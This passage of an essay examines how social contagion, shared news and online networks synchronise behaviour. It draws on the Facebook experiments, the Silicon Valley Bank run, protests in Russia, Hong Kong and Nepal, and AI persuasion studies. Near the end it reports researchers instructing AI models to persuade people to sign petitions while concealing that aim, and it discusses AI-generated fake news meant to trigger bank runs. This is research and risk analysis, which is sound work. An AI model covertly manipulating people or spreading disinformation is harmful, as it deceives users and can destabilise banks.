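In January 2012, Facebook also tested whether users' emotions could spread without direct conversation. For one week, it hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, others saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

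People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. If the word counts followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.02 would mean that a random user who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively than a random user from the control group 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

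Kramer and his co-authors argued that even tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale because they could change hundreds of thousands of posts a day. Tiny effects may matter for public health, but this experiment measured changes in wording over a week, and word counts are at best a rough guide to feelings. It provides no evidence that anyone behaved differently offline. The experiment also caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

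### Why clusters are weak evidence of contagion

Most claims about social contagion come from observation rather than experiments. Christakis and Fowler (2007) made perhaps the most famous one in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*. They reconstructed a network of 12,067 people from the files of the Framingham Heart Study, whose staff had recorded participants' relatives and close friends to help trace the participants later. People were 57% more likely to become obese if someone they had named as a friend became obese, though the confidence interval ran from 6% to 123%. Obese people clustered in the network up to three steps apart, such as a friend of a friend of a friend.

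Christakis and Fowler knew that homophily or shared surroundings could produce the same pattern. They tried to rule out homophily by accounting for the friend's earlier weight. They argued against shared surroundings by looking at which person had named the other as a friend. If a new fast-food restaurant were making both friends fatter, this should not matter. But they found no clear association when only the other person considered it a friendship.

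This argument is clever, but it doesn't settle the matter. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may have inspired him (contagion), the two may have become friends because they both like taking risks (homophily), or the bridge may be collapsing, which gives both of them a reason to jump (a common driver).

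Their proof concerns an unmeasured trait, such as a taste for risk, that affects both whom people befriend and what they do. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes risk and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ian does too. People who like risk are more likely to jump, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. Adjusting for Ian's past behaviour does not remove the problem, because that behaviour is only an imperfect guide to his taste for risk. Exactly the same data can therefore arise with or without contagion. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need strong assumptions, or measurements of all the traits that shape either people's behaviour or their choice of friends.

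Shalizi and Thomas also simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and still found that the direction of friendship mattered. This can happen when people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and the hidden trait affects behaviour more strongly at some levels than at others. These results show that the Framingham data could not establish that obesity spreads between friends, though it may still do so.

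*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) also suggests that measuring every relevant trait is unlikely to be possible, since few datasets on social networks are anywhere near detailed enough. Even partial measurements can make a large difference, though. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (2009), Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile service in July 2007. Adoption looked highly contagious, with friends two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates had been shuffled among users.

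The researchers then used 46 characteristics, including age, location and the kinds of pages people read, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted. They matched users who had such a friend with equally likely users who did not. In the first two weeks, having an adopter friend appeared to make users nine times as likely to adopt when they were compared with random users, but only about three times as likely when they were compared with matched users. Overall, the random comparisons overstated influence by 300–700%, and homophily, the tendency of friends to be similar, explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

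The real share may be even higher, because matching on 46 characteristics cannot remove similarities in other traits, as Shalizi and Thomas observe. Similarity also explained much of why friends adopted at around the same time. For friends who adopted on the same day, the random comparison overstated influence by about 200%.

When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can sometimes use a chance event that affects one friend but not the other. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also the posts of their friends in cities where it was dry. Because friendship doesn't affect where it rains, this is better evidence of contagion than friends having similar moods.

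### News spreads differently from behaviour

One person can tell you that a bank is in trouble, but you may want to hear it from several people before you move your money. A piece of news or a virus usually needs only one contact to spread. Sociologists call this a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people usually need reinforcement from several contacts, much as people in Granovetter's model wait until enough others have joined.

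News travels quickly along ties between distant groups, because each tie reaches people who haven't heard it yet. But a behaviour that needs reinforcement may spread better in a tight-knit group, where a person's friends know one another and several of them can adopt it in turn.

Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and randomly placed them in networks of 98 to 144. Everyone had six or eight anonymous "health buddies", depending on the trial. A person's buddies were often buddies with one another in the clustered networks, but rarely in the random ones. Centola invited the buddies of one person in each network to register for a health forum. Whenever someone registered, their buddies received an email inviting them to register too.

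Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks as in the random ones, and reached 54% of people on average, compared with 38%. People were significantly more likely to register after two invitations than after one, and slightly more likely still after three. Over 30% of those who registered after two invitations later returned to the forum, compared with fewer than 15% of those who registered after one.

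Registering for a forum takes almost no effort. Centola expected harder behaviours, such as starting a diet, to need more reinforcement, and the same is probably true of joining a protest. A much larger experiment has since confirmed the basic effect, though also for a fairly easy decision. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, analysed a marketing campaign covering more than two million people, in which either one or two of a person's friends were encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. If each friend independently had a 10% chance of persuading someone, at least one of two friends would succeed 19% of the time, because both would fail 81% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that two friends had a larger combined effect than independent influence would produce.

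Clustered networks spread behaviour better only under some conditions, which Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025) modelled in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*. Each tie that gives someone a second prompt could have reached someone new instead, so the benefit of clustering depends on how much a second prompt raises the chance that a person acts and how often people act after only one.

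None of these experiments tested whether repeated advice from one chatbot has the same effect as the same advice from several friends. It might not, since a user who knows the advice comes from a single source has less reason to treat each repetition as new support.

### Election day supplied the timing

The extra votes in 2010 were simultaneous because Facebook showed its message on election day, and anyone who acted on it had to vote before the polls closed. About 89 million people voted in that election, so the estimated 340,000 extra votes, including those gained through friends' influence, added roughly 0.4% to activity that the election had already synchronized. If Facebook had encouraged people to see a dentist instead, an equally persuasive message would probably have spread the extra visits over weeks or months.

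At the imaginary bank with a million customers, a similar rise of 0.39 percentage points would add 3,900 withdrawals to the usual 10,000 a day. That is far more than chance would produce if customers normally decided independently, but it would not become a run unless the first withdrawals frightened other customers.

Facebook's message was almost the same for everyone, so the experiment shows that a common driver can work with very little personalization. The one personal element was the friends' faces, which seem to account for the message's effect on turnout. A private conversation with a chatbot normally includes nothing like them, so in that respect it is closer to the informational message, which had no detectable effect on turnout. But unlike a banner, a chatbot can ask someone why they aren't planning to vote, or help them work out how to get to the polls after work.

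## The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. Unlike the voters on Facebook, they had no fixed date for acting, but the bank had made an alarming announcement the day before, and anyone who waited risked finding that the bank had run out of money.

### From announcement to closure

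The bank had real problems. It served technology startups and the venture capital firms that invest in them, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as money poured into the industry. It invested much of the new deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity had unrealized losses of about $15.2 billion at the end of 2022, almost as much as its capital of $15.5 billion. A bank can carry such losses for years if it doesn't have to sell the bonds.

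Late on Wednesday 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. The same day, another bank, Silvergate, announced that it was winding down. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, later told Congress that rumours linking the two banks had started the run (Fortune, 2023), though he had an obvious interest in blaming rumours.

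Tweets containing SIVB, the company's share symbol, jumped at about 6 a.m. Pacific Time on Thursday. Tweets using the bank's name followed about two and a half hours later, according to *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023). The people who use share symbols are mostly investors, so the alarm may have spread from shareholders to depositors.

Withdrawals accelerated from the morning into the afternoon. *Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (Hewlett, 2023), in which California's chief banking regulator presented her department's review, describes a surge of messages about a bank run on social media, private message boards and apps. Many of the bank's venture capital customers were suggesting that companies withdraw their money. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion within about eight hours, or nearly $1.5 million a second. The bank paid out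 about $36 billion, and the other $6 billion was still in the queue when it closed. It tried to borrow against its assets but could not arrange the loans in time, and by the close of business its cash balance was minus $958 million.

Overnight, the bank told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals on Friday. Together with Thursday's requests, that would have been about 85% of its deposits. Hewlett's department closed the bank at 8:39 a.m. on Friday 10 March. On Sunday, the federal authorities announced that all depositors would have access to all their money on Monday, so depositors who had left their money in the bank lost nothing.

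The largest previous run in the United States, at Washington Mutual in 2008, peaked at $2.8 billion in a day and took 16 days to drain about 10% of deposits. Bank regulators at the time treated a loss of around 2% of deposits in one day as a stress scenario.

The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* attributes the run partly to social media and partly to a tight network of investors and technology firms that withdrew "in a coordinated manner". In an interview quoted by NBC San Diego, one financial technology investor called it a "hysteria-induced bank run caused by VCs" (venture capitalists). A venture capital firm is somewhat like the shared adviser in Aumann's theory because it advises many companies at once, and a founder whose investor recommends withdrawing can guess that the investor's other companies are hearing the same thing.

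The run may also have involved fewer people than one would expect from the amount withdrawn. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion in total, according to Truthout's *The 10 Largest Deposit Accounts at SVB Held $13 Billion*. If their holders had withdrawn everything on Thursday, that money would have made up nearly a third of the day's withdrawals.

### Why sensible depositors run

In 1983, the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a run can destroy even a sound bank. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank puts the money into loans and bonds that take years to pay off, so it can repay a few customers today but not all of them.

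Suppose a depositor has $1 in a bank. If she stays, she gets $1.05 when the bank survives and nothing when it fails. If she leaves now, she gets $1. With q as the chance of failure, staying is worth 1.05(1 − q) on average, so leaving is better when

**1.05(1 − q) < 1, or q > 0.05/1.05 ≈ 4.8%**

The chance of failure depends on what other depositors do. Suppose 100 people have $1 each in this bank, which can repay 20 of them from cash but would have to sell its loans at a ruinous price to repay more. If everyone expects the others to stay, they all stay and the bank survives, but if everyone expects the others to leave, they all leave and it fails. Either expectation proves correct, even though the bank holds the same loans in both cases.

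Suppose each depositor sees a 4% chance that too many others will leave, and so everybody stays. A rumour then raises the figure to 6%, which gives everybody a reason to leave. The rumour only has to make depositors slightly more worried about one another, and doesn't have to convince anyone that the loans are bad. Real depositors hold different beliefs and would not all switch at the same point, but those who leave first give the rest more reason to follow, as in Granovetter's crowd. Depositors also have a reason to hurry, because anyone who leaves too late gets nothing either.

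Deposit insurance changes this calculation. If a depositor would recover a share r of her money after a failure, leaving is better only when q exceeds 0.05/(1.05 − r):

| Share recovered if the bank fails | Chance of failure above which leaving is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 100% (fully insured) | Never |

A depositor who expects to recover 90% can therefore tolerate about seven times as much risk as one who expects to lose everything. But the example ignores delays. A startup that needs its deposit to pay wages on Friday may not care much that it would get most of the money back by the summer.

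Later theorists combined this logic with the ordinary explanation that people leave weak banks. They argued that a run usually begins with bad news about the bank and grows because depositors fear that others will withdraw. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites a study of a large Greek bank that attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to changed expectations about what other depositors would do.

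### Did Twitter make it worse?

The best-known evidence comes from *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which used roughly 5.4 million tweets to compare US banks during the turmoil. The researchers had no hourly data on deposits, so they used share prices as a stand-in. To make sure that falling prices were not causing the tweets, they measured how much people tweeted about each bank between 1 January and 15 February, well before the run, and then how far its shares fell between 1 and 15 March.

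Banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value, according to Cookson and colleagues, whose June 2023 draft had put the gap at 6.6 points. The gap remained after they adjusted for the two obvious weaknesses that could have explained it, losses on bonds and the share of deposits without insurance. Twitter exposure also made more difference at banks with these weaknesses, and it predicted larger outflows of deposits over the first quarter of 2023.

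In hourly data, heavy attention on Twitter over the previous four hours predicted further falls in share prices. This is weaker evidence, since bad news can cause both the tweets and the selling.

Gam and colleagues asked whether anything similar happens in calm times. They took quarterly data on listed US banks from 2009 to 2022 and sorted the banks into thirds by the number of tweets about them. When profits fell, all three groups tended to lose "non-core" deposits, which include large uninsured savings. But these deposits were 74% more sensitive to profits in the most tweeted-about third than in the least. If return on equity dropped by 10 percentage points, banks in the most tweeted-about third lost more of these deposits than banks in the least, by about 1% of the bank's assets over two quarters. When the researchers adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter,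 the gap was closer to 0.6%, and the middle third no longer differed clearly from the least tweeted-about third.

In November 2017, Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet, which created a partial natural experiment. People then tweeted more about banks that had previously attracted little attention, and those banks' non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor profits. But this study describes a change in the rate of withdrawals over six months, which a bank can plan for much more easily than losing a quarter of its deposits in a day.

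Both studies suggest that the amount of attention matters more than its tone. Cookson and colleagues found that negative tweets did not amplify the risk of a run, while widely retweeted ones seemed to be especially important. Gam and colleagues did find an effect of negative tone, but the effect of attention was more than three times as large. One would expect this if depositors were reacting partly to each other. A depositor who sees a tweet with thousands of retweets knows that thousands of others have seen it too, so it is closer to common knowledge than a private warning could be.

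### Were the depositors the real cause?

Sceptics can reply that the bank was vulnerable to a run even without Twitter. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% at other large US banks, and more than half came from companies backed by venture capital. The Federal Reserve linked the failure directly to this concentration and to poor risk management. Nearly all of the money belonged in the upper rows of the table, and many of the depositors knew one another.

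The comparison between banks answers part of this objection. It adjusts for uninsured deposits, so Twitter exposure can't merely be another sign of them. But a balance sheet doesn't show whether a bank's customers share investors or belong to the same group chats. Customers who do would probably tweet more about their bank and withdraw their money faster, even if the tweets had no effect. This is the problem of homophily again, and it remains because Twitter exposure wasn't assigned to banks at random.

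A comparison between banks also can't determine how much of the $42 billion left because of Twitter. The Federal Reserve wrote in its review, which Hewlett quotes, that it is "quite difficult" to separate causes using a single event. Hewlett's department concluded that the uninsured deposits made the bank vulnerable, while social media and digital banking increased the speed and volume of withdrawals. That seems about right. Depositors had good reasons to leave a bank whose bond losses nearly matched its capital, and they might well have emptied it without social media or digital banking, though it would probably have taken them more than a day. Washington Mutual's customers ran in 2008, three years before the first full banking app.

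### AI-generated rumours and AI advice

In February 2025, a British research company, Say No to Disinfo, and a communications firm, Fenimore Harper, published a test of whether AI could start a bank run. They used generative AI to produce false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, then showed them to people in the UK. Of the 500 polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. Roughly 80% said they would probably share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The firms calculated that £10 of targeted advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

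That calculation assumes people would do what they say they would. Moving money takes effort, and a customer who reads a post may see the bank's denial, ask a friend or lose interest before opening a banking app. Clicks on "I Voted" similarly overstated voting in Facebook's experiment. Most people in Britain also have less in the bank than deposit insurance covers, so they would have little to gain by withdrawing their money.

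The 60.8% is also a share of the people who saw the false material, not a treatment effect. Some of them might have said they were likely to move their money without seeing it, perhaps for a better interest rate. Being "likely" to move their money also doesn't mean they would do so on the same day, as many depositors did after Silicon Valley Bank's announcement in March 2023.

International bodies treat AI-driven bank runs as a serious risk that has not yet happened. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that generative AI could help malicious actors cause flash crashes and bank runs through disinformation, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). The AI incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classified the British study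 as a "hazard" because no run had occurred, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025).

Honest advice given in private could have a similar effect to this kind of disinformation, which is public and has to be spread on purpose. Suppose a startup with $5 million in Silicon Valley Bank had asked a chatbot on the morning of 9 March whether to move it. Only $250,000 was certain to be insured, the bank had just announced a large loss, and moving the money would have cost very little. A careful adviser would probably have recommended moving it, and would have been right to give the same advice to every other startup in that position. If thousands of them had asked, the bank's announcement would have prompted them to do so on the same morning, and the similar answers could have added to the run even if all of them were accurate.

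A chatbot could also slow a run by telling a worried customer with $3,000 in savings that insurance covers all of it. That reassurance would be correct for most customers at most banks, but at Silicon Valley Bank it would have applied to only about 6% of deposits.

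## Protests organised online in Russia, Hong Kong and Nepal

Protesters have to turn up in person and may face arrest, so who else takes part matters much more to them than to a depositor, who can join a bank run from her phone at little risk. Online networks helped people organise large protests in Russia in 2011 and Nepal in 2025, and researchers in Hong Kong ran experiments on why individual students marched. The Russian evidence comes from comparing hundreds of cities. The Hong Kong experiments randomised individuals, but at only one university, and Nepal is a single event with nothing to compare it to.

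### Russia, December 2011

On 4 December 2011, Russia held parliamentary elections in which widespread fraud favoured the ruling party, United Russia. Videos of ballot stuffing spread online, while most traditional media ignored the story. On 10 December, close to 100,000 people rallied in Moscow, and others protested in many smaller cities that weekend.

Protests were more common in cities where more people used VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. This alone doesn't show that VK caused protests, because people who join a social network may also be more likely to protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) dealt with this problem by using chance differences in where VK spread first. Pavel Durov launched the network in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He approved each account himself, and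 the first users were mostly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home tended to join early, followed by those people's friends. VK therefore started spreading earlier in cities that happened to send several students to the university in Durov's time.

Cities that send many students to a leading university may be unusual in other ways. So the researchers compared the number of students born within two years of Durov with the numbers from the same city who were three to seven years older or younger. If a city sent five students in Durov's cohort and two in each of the others, the difference was probably due to chance. A 10% larger Durov cohort predicted about 1.4% more VK users in 2011, while the sizes of the older and younger cohorts made no clear difference.

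Using only this chance variation, the researchers estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest there that weekend by 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%. Both estimates are very uncertain. The first could be from 1.6 to 11.6 points, and the second from about 1% to more than 50%. Only about 0.4% of residents joined the protests in cities that had them, so 1,000 extra VK users meant roughly 50 extra protesters.

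These figures come from Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, which replaced the original and still widely quoted 4.6 points and 19%. The researchers had used wrong coordinates for 58 of their 625 cities. These errors affected two control variables, the straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The corrected distances were almost perfectly correlated, and with both in the analysis, the link between Durov's cohort and VK use nearly vanished. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of the link and should normally be at least 10, fell to 0.7.

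The researchers argue that this is a technical problem caused by including two nearly identical variables. They prefer to use driving distances instead, which raises the F-statistic to about 14. This is reasonable, since students probably travelled by road, but they chose it after seeing the original method fail. However, cities with more students in Durov's cohort had more protests even with the corrected straight-line distances, and VK is the obvious explanation. The original analysis also found no sign that VK use in 2011 predicted protests before VK existed, including those of the late Soviet period and a wave of labour protests between 1997 and 2002.

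### Did VK change people's minds?

VK could have increased protest by turning people against the government or by making it easier for people who already opposed it to act together. Under the first explanation, support for United Russia should have been lower in the cities where VK had its lucky head start, but it was, if anything, higher. In a large survey taken weeks before the election, people in those cities were also more likely to say the government's work was good and getting better. They were no more willing to protest than people elsewhere. The original paper reported that they were less willing, but after the correction the difference could easily be chance. Most political posts on VK before the election were neutral, and many were jokes or funny stories about the country's leaders.

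Other evidence points towards coordination. About two-thirds of the cities with protests had VK groups or event pages for organising them, where anyone with an account could read the details. VK's effect was larger in bigger cities, where organising a crowd is harder. Protests were also smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. Both networks carried news of the fraud, but people on different networks could not easily organise with each other. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, a one-standard-deviation increase in this split (a typical difference between cities) was associated with 37% fewer protesters. Users were not randomly divided between the networks, so this last result is only suggestive.

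VK use also seemed to make no difference to protests until about a quarter of a city's population used it. Above that level, protests grew as use rose. Granovetter's model predicts roughly this pattern, but the researchers did not use their natural experiment to test it.

This evidence cannot rule out that VK also changed minds in the six days between the election and the weekend. The survey came too early to capture anger about the fraud. Enikolopov and colleagues also cite an online survey in which 67% of protesters had learned of the upcoming protests from VK. They reply that the protesters' demands went well beyond the election, and that VK still seemed to raise the pro-government vote in 2016. The correction weakened the 2016 result. Coordination still looks like the larger effect, because VK increased protest against the government even though it left people slightly friendlier to it.

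The result may not hold in other countries, or even in Russia today. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023), a later summary, points out that the protests surprised the government, which had no time to prepare. Russia's security service asked Durov to block protest groups, and he refused. A government that expects protests can censor such groups or flood them with its own posts.

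The Russian case suggests that a technology can increase protest without persuading anyone, by helping people find the time and place. A chatbot that searches the web can do that too. But VK users could also see who else had joined a protest group, and some may have felt pressure when friends announced that they were going. To have the same effect, a chatbot would have to tell its users what other people planned to do.

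### Telling students how many others would march

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when people receive this kind of information, in an experiment with more than 1,200 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The experiment focused on one of the marches that supporters of democracy held every 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China in 1997.

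A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and had them guess how many other students planned to go, with rewards for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset of the students the true figure. Afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone.

The same figure raised some students' expectations of turnout and lowered others'. If 20% were planning to march, for example, a student who had guessed 10% would now expect a bigger crowd, and one who had guessed 40% would expect a smaller one. An average across all the students could hide these opposite reactions, so the researchers analysed the two groups separately.

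Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their peers planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. This is the reverse of what Granovetter's model assumes.

The researchers suggest three possible reasons. A student who wants the march to succeed can leave the work to others if enough of them are going. Students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown. Finally, marching in a small crowd shows more commitment, which may appeal to people who want their friends to see how strongly they feel. The evidence for each reason is only suggestive.

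Turnout was self-reported, but the usual problems with such experiments would not easily explain this result. If students had wanted to please the researchers, or had taken high numbers as a sign that the cause was good, higher numbers should have made them more likely to march. In a separate check, students also seemed willing to answer sensitive political questions honestly.

Cantoni and colleagues do not think all protests work this way. Hong Kong's march was part of a long-running movement, in a place that still protected basic freedoms of speech and association, and anyone who stayed at home could march the next year. They expect the opposite reaction to be more likely in a one-off protest that will end with either the fall of a dictator or the crushing of the movement, because each protester then badly needs the crowd to be large.

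An AI that told its users how many others were going to act could therefore amplify or dampen a burst. A forecast of mass withdrawals would speed up a bank run, but an accurate forecast of a large turnout before a march like Hong Kong's would lead some people to think they weren't needed. Someone who had a chatbot exaggerate the numbers to increase turnout might reduce it instead, and would have trouble predicting which would happen.

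### Paying students to attend

Most of the people in those forecasts were strangers or distant acquaintances. Friends seem to have a different effect. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) studied students at the same university around the 2017 march. They offered a random group HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the crowd, which took about five minutes but required being at the march. They paid for the task rather than for attendance to try to attract people similar to ordinary protesters. They made some of the other students a similar offer to count crowds in metro stations on a different weekend, so that they could check that the money itself was not changing people's answers.

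The researchers also divided the students by subject and year of study, and varied the share of participants in each group who received the protest offer: none, 1%, 50% or 75%. The offer raised attendance in 2017 regardless of the share. A year later, when nobody received an offer, students who had received one in 2017 were still more likely to march, but only if at least half of the participants in their group had received it.

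The most likely explanation is friendship. Students in groups where many participants were paid made more new or stronger friendships with politically active people, and were the most likely to follow through on plans to march. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the students' political views had changed, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change. The groups were also only a rough measure of who was friends with whom. Usually between 10% and 20% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey, so half of the participants in a group may have been only 5% or 10% of all the students in that subject and year.

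Bursztyn and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the earlier experiment. A large turnout by strangers changes how much a person's own attendance matters and how likely a crackdown is. When friends go, attending is more enjoyable and easier to arrange, and staying at home is more awkward.

An AI that persuaded scattered individuals to attend a protest might therefore produce one large crowd without building a movement. To have a lasting effect, it would probably need to reach many people in the same social circles, and they would need to meet. Telling people that three of their friends are going could also have the opposite effect to telling them that thousands of people are going. A chatbot usually has no information about its users' friends or their plans, though an assistant built into a messaging app might.

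### Nepal, September 2025

In the summer of 2025, posts about "nepo kids", politicians' children who showed off their wealth online, spread widely among young people in Nepal. On 4 September, the government ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, because their owners had not registered with the authorities. TikTok had registered and remained available.

Activists used social media and Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, to tell people when and where to gather. On 8 September, thousands of mostly young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds set fire to parliament and other government buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

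With no government in place, young people used a Discord server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should lead the country. A poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister on 12 September. The debate and poll cannot have caused Oli's resignation, because they took place after it.

Activists told reporters that they had used ChatGPT and similar AI tools to make short videos about corruption and the "nepo kids". These videos were posted publicly, so they are not evidence that private conversations with chatbots led anyone to protest.

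The ban was one of several causes of the uprising. People had been angry about corruption and a lack of jobs long before it. The ban added a new grievance and gave everyone a reason to act in the same week. It was also close to common knowledge, because anyone who found Facebook blocked knew that millions of others had found the same. The organisers then chose the day and the place. The killings on 8 September brought out much larger and more violent crowds the next day.

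A single uprising isn't enough to estimate how much each of these mattered. The ban shows that people can organise after losing many of their usual networks. This need not contradict the Russian study, because many Nepalis got around the block with virtual private networks, TikTok still worked, and people who had used these platforms for years already knew one another.

### What a private conversation leaves out

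In all three places, the grievance, the means of organising and the date came from different sources:

| | Grievance | Means of organising | What set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | Election fraud | VK groups and event pages | The first weekend after the election |
| Hong Kong, yearly | Limits on democratic rights | An established movement | The anniversary of the 1997 handover |
| Nepal, 2025 | Corruption, then the ban, then the killings | Discord and social media | The ban and the organisers' call, then the killings |

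A chatbot talking to one person at a time would have to make up for the lack of most of this. It could tell people the publicly announced date and place, and it might persuade someone who already shared the grievance to join. But it would struggle to create a grievance that thousands of strangers all knew they shared. It also has no crowd to show them, unless fake accounts create the appearance of one elsewhere.

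However, many people join protests through private contacts rather than in response to a public call. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study of volunteers in the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign for civil rights in Mississippi, which found that supportive networks helped turn strong beliefs into action. On Facebook in 2010, only close friends detectably influenced whether people voted. So private conversations can also mobilize people.

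A friend who invites you to a march is usually going too, so you will have company and she will notice if you don't come. A chatbot can't offer either of these, but it could help you write to ten friends, whose replies would show you who else was going.

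## Experiments in which AI conversations led people to act

Researchers have begun to test whether a private conversation with an AI model can lead people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments with real petitions. People who discussed a petition with an AI were much more likely to sign it than people who discussed something else.

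### Signing a real petition

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They replaced two of the petitions for the second experiment. About 80% of participants then talked to a leading AI model that was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest talked to a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average, with around five messages from each side.

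Afterwards, everyone could sign the petition by going to a separate web page, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Completed signatures are a much better measure than what people say they intend to do, though some participants may have signed to please whoever was paying them.

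In the first experiment, run in September 2025 with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, run in March 2026 with 9,950, they raised it by 19.7 points. The second experiment used newer models, but the researchers also changed the models' instructions and some of the petitions, so the larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are more persuasive.

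The effects on money and effort were more modest. Participants in the first experiment received a bonus of between 50p and £4. Those who had the persuasive conversation gave 8p more of it to the petition's organisation than the control group did, or about 5% of the bonus. They could also raise money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, and they clicked only 2.3 more times than the control group. When the researchers left out a petition about child poverty, the difference in clicks could have been due to chance. When participants could switch the donation to another charity, those who had the persuasive conversation were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In the second experiment, participants who had the persuasive conversation were 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation for a 25p donation that cost them nothing.

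### Attitudes and actions

Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes, but this study measured both attitudes and actions. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between increased support for the petitions and signatures gained was only 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These weak correlations suggest that changing minds was not what produced the signatures.

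These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The figures also compare strategies rather than people, so a participant whose mind changed may still have been more likely to sign.

The evidence that information affects attitudes and signing differently is more convincing. The more an instruction to the model left participants feeling they had learned, the more it tended to shift their attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between feeling informed and signing were slightly negative. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

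The other strategies drew on well-known ideas from psychology. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. Other models appealed to emotion, encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values, asked them to imagine regretting inaction, or explained what one person's action could achieve. A model that could combine all of these techniques did best, at 23.7 points. The best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people into the conversation may matter more than choosing the right technique.

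The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters had less room to agree more strongly, and concluded that it was not. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, these conversations mostly mobilized people who already agreed, much as VK seems to have done in Russia.

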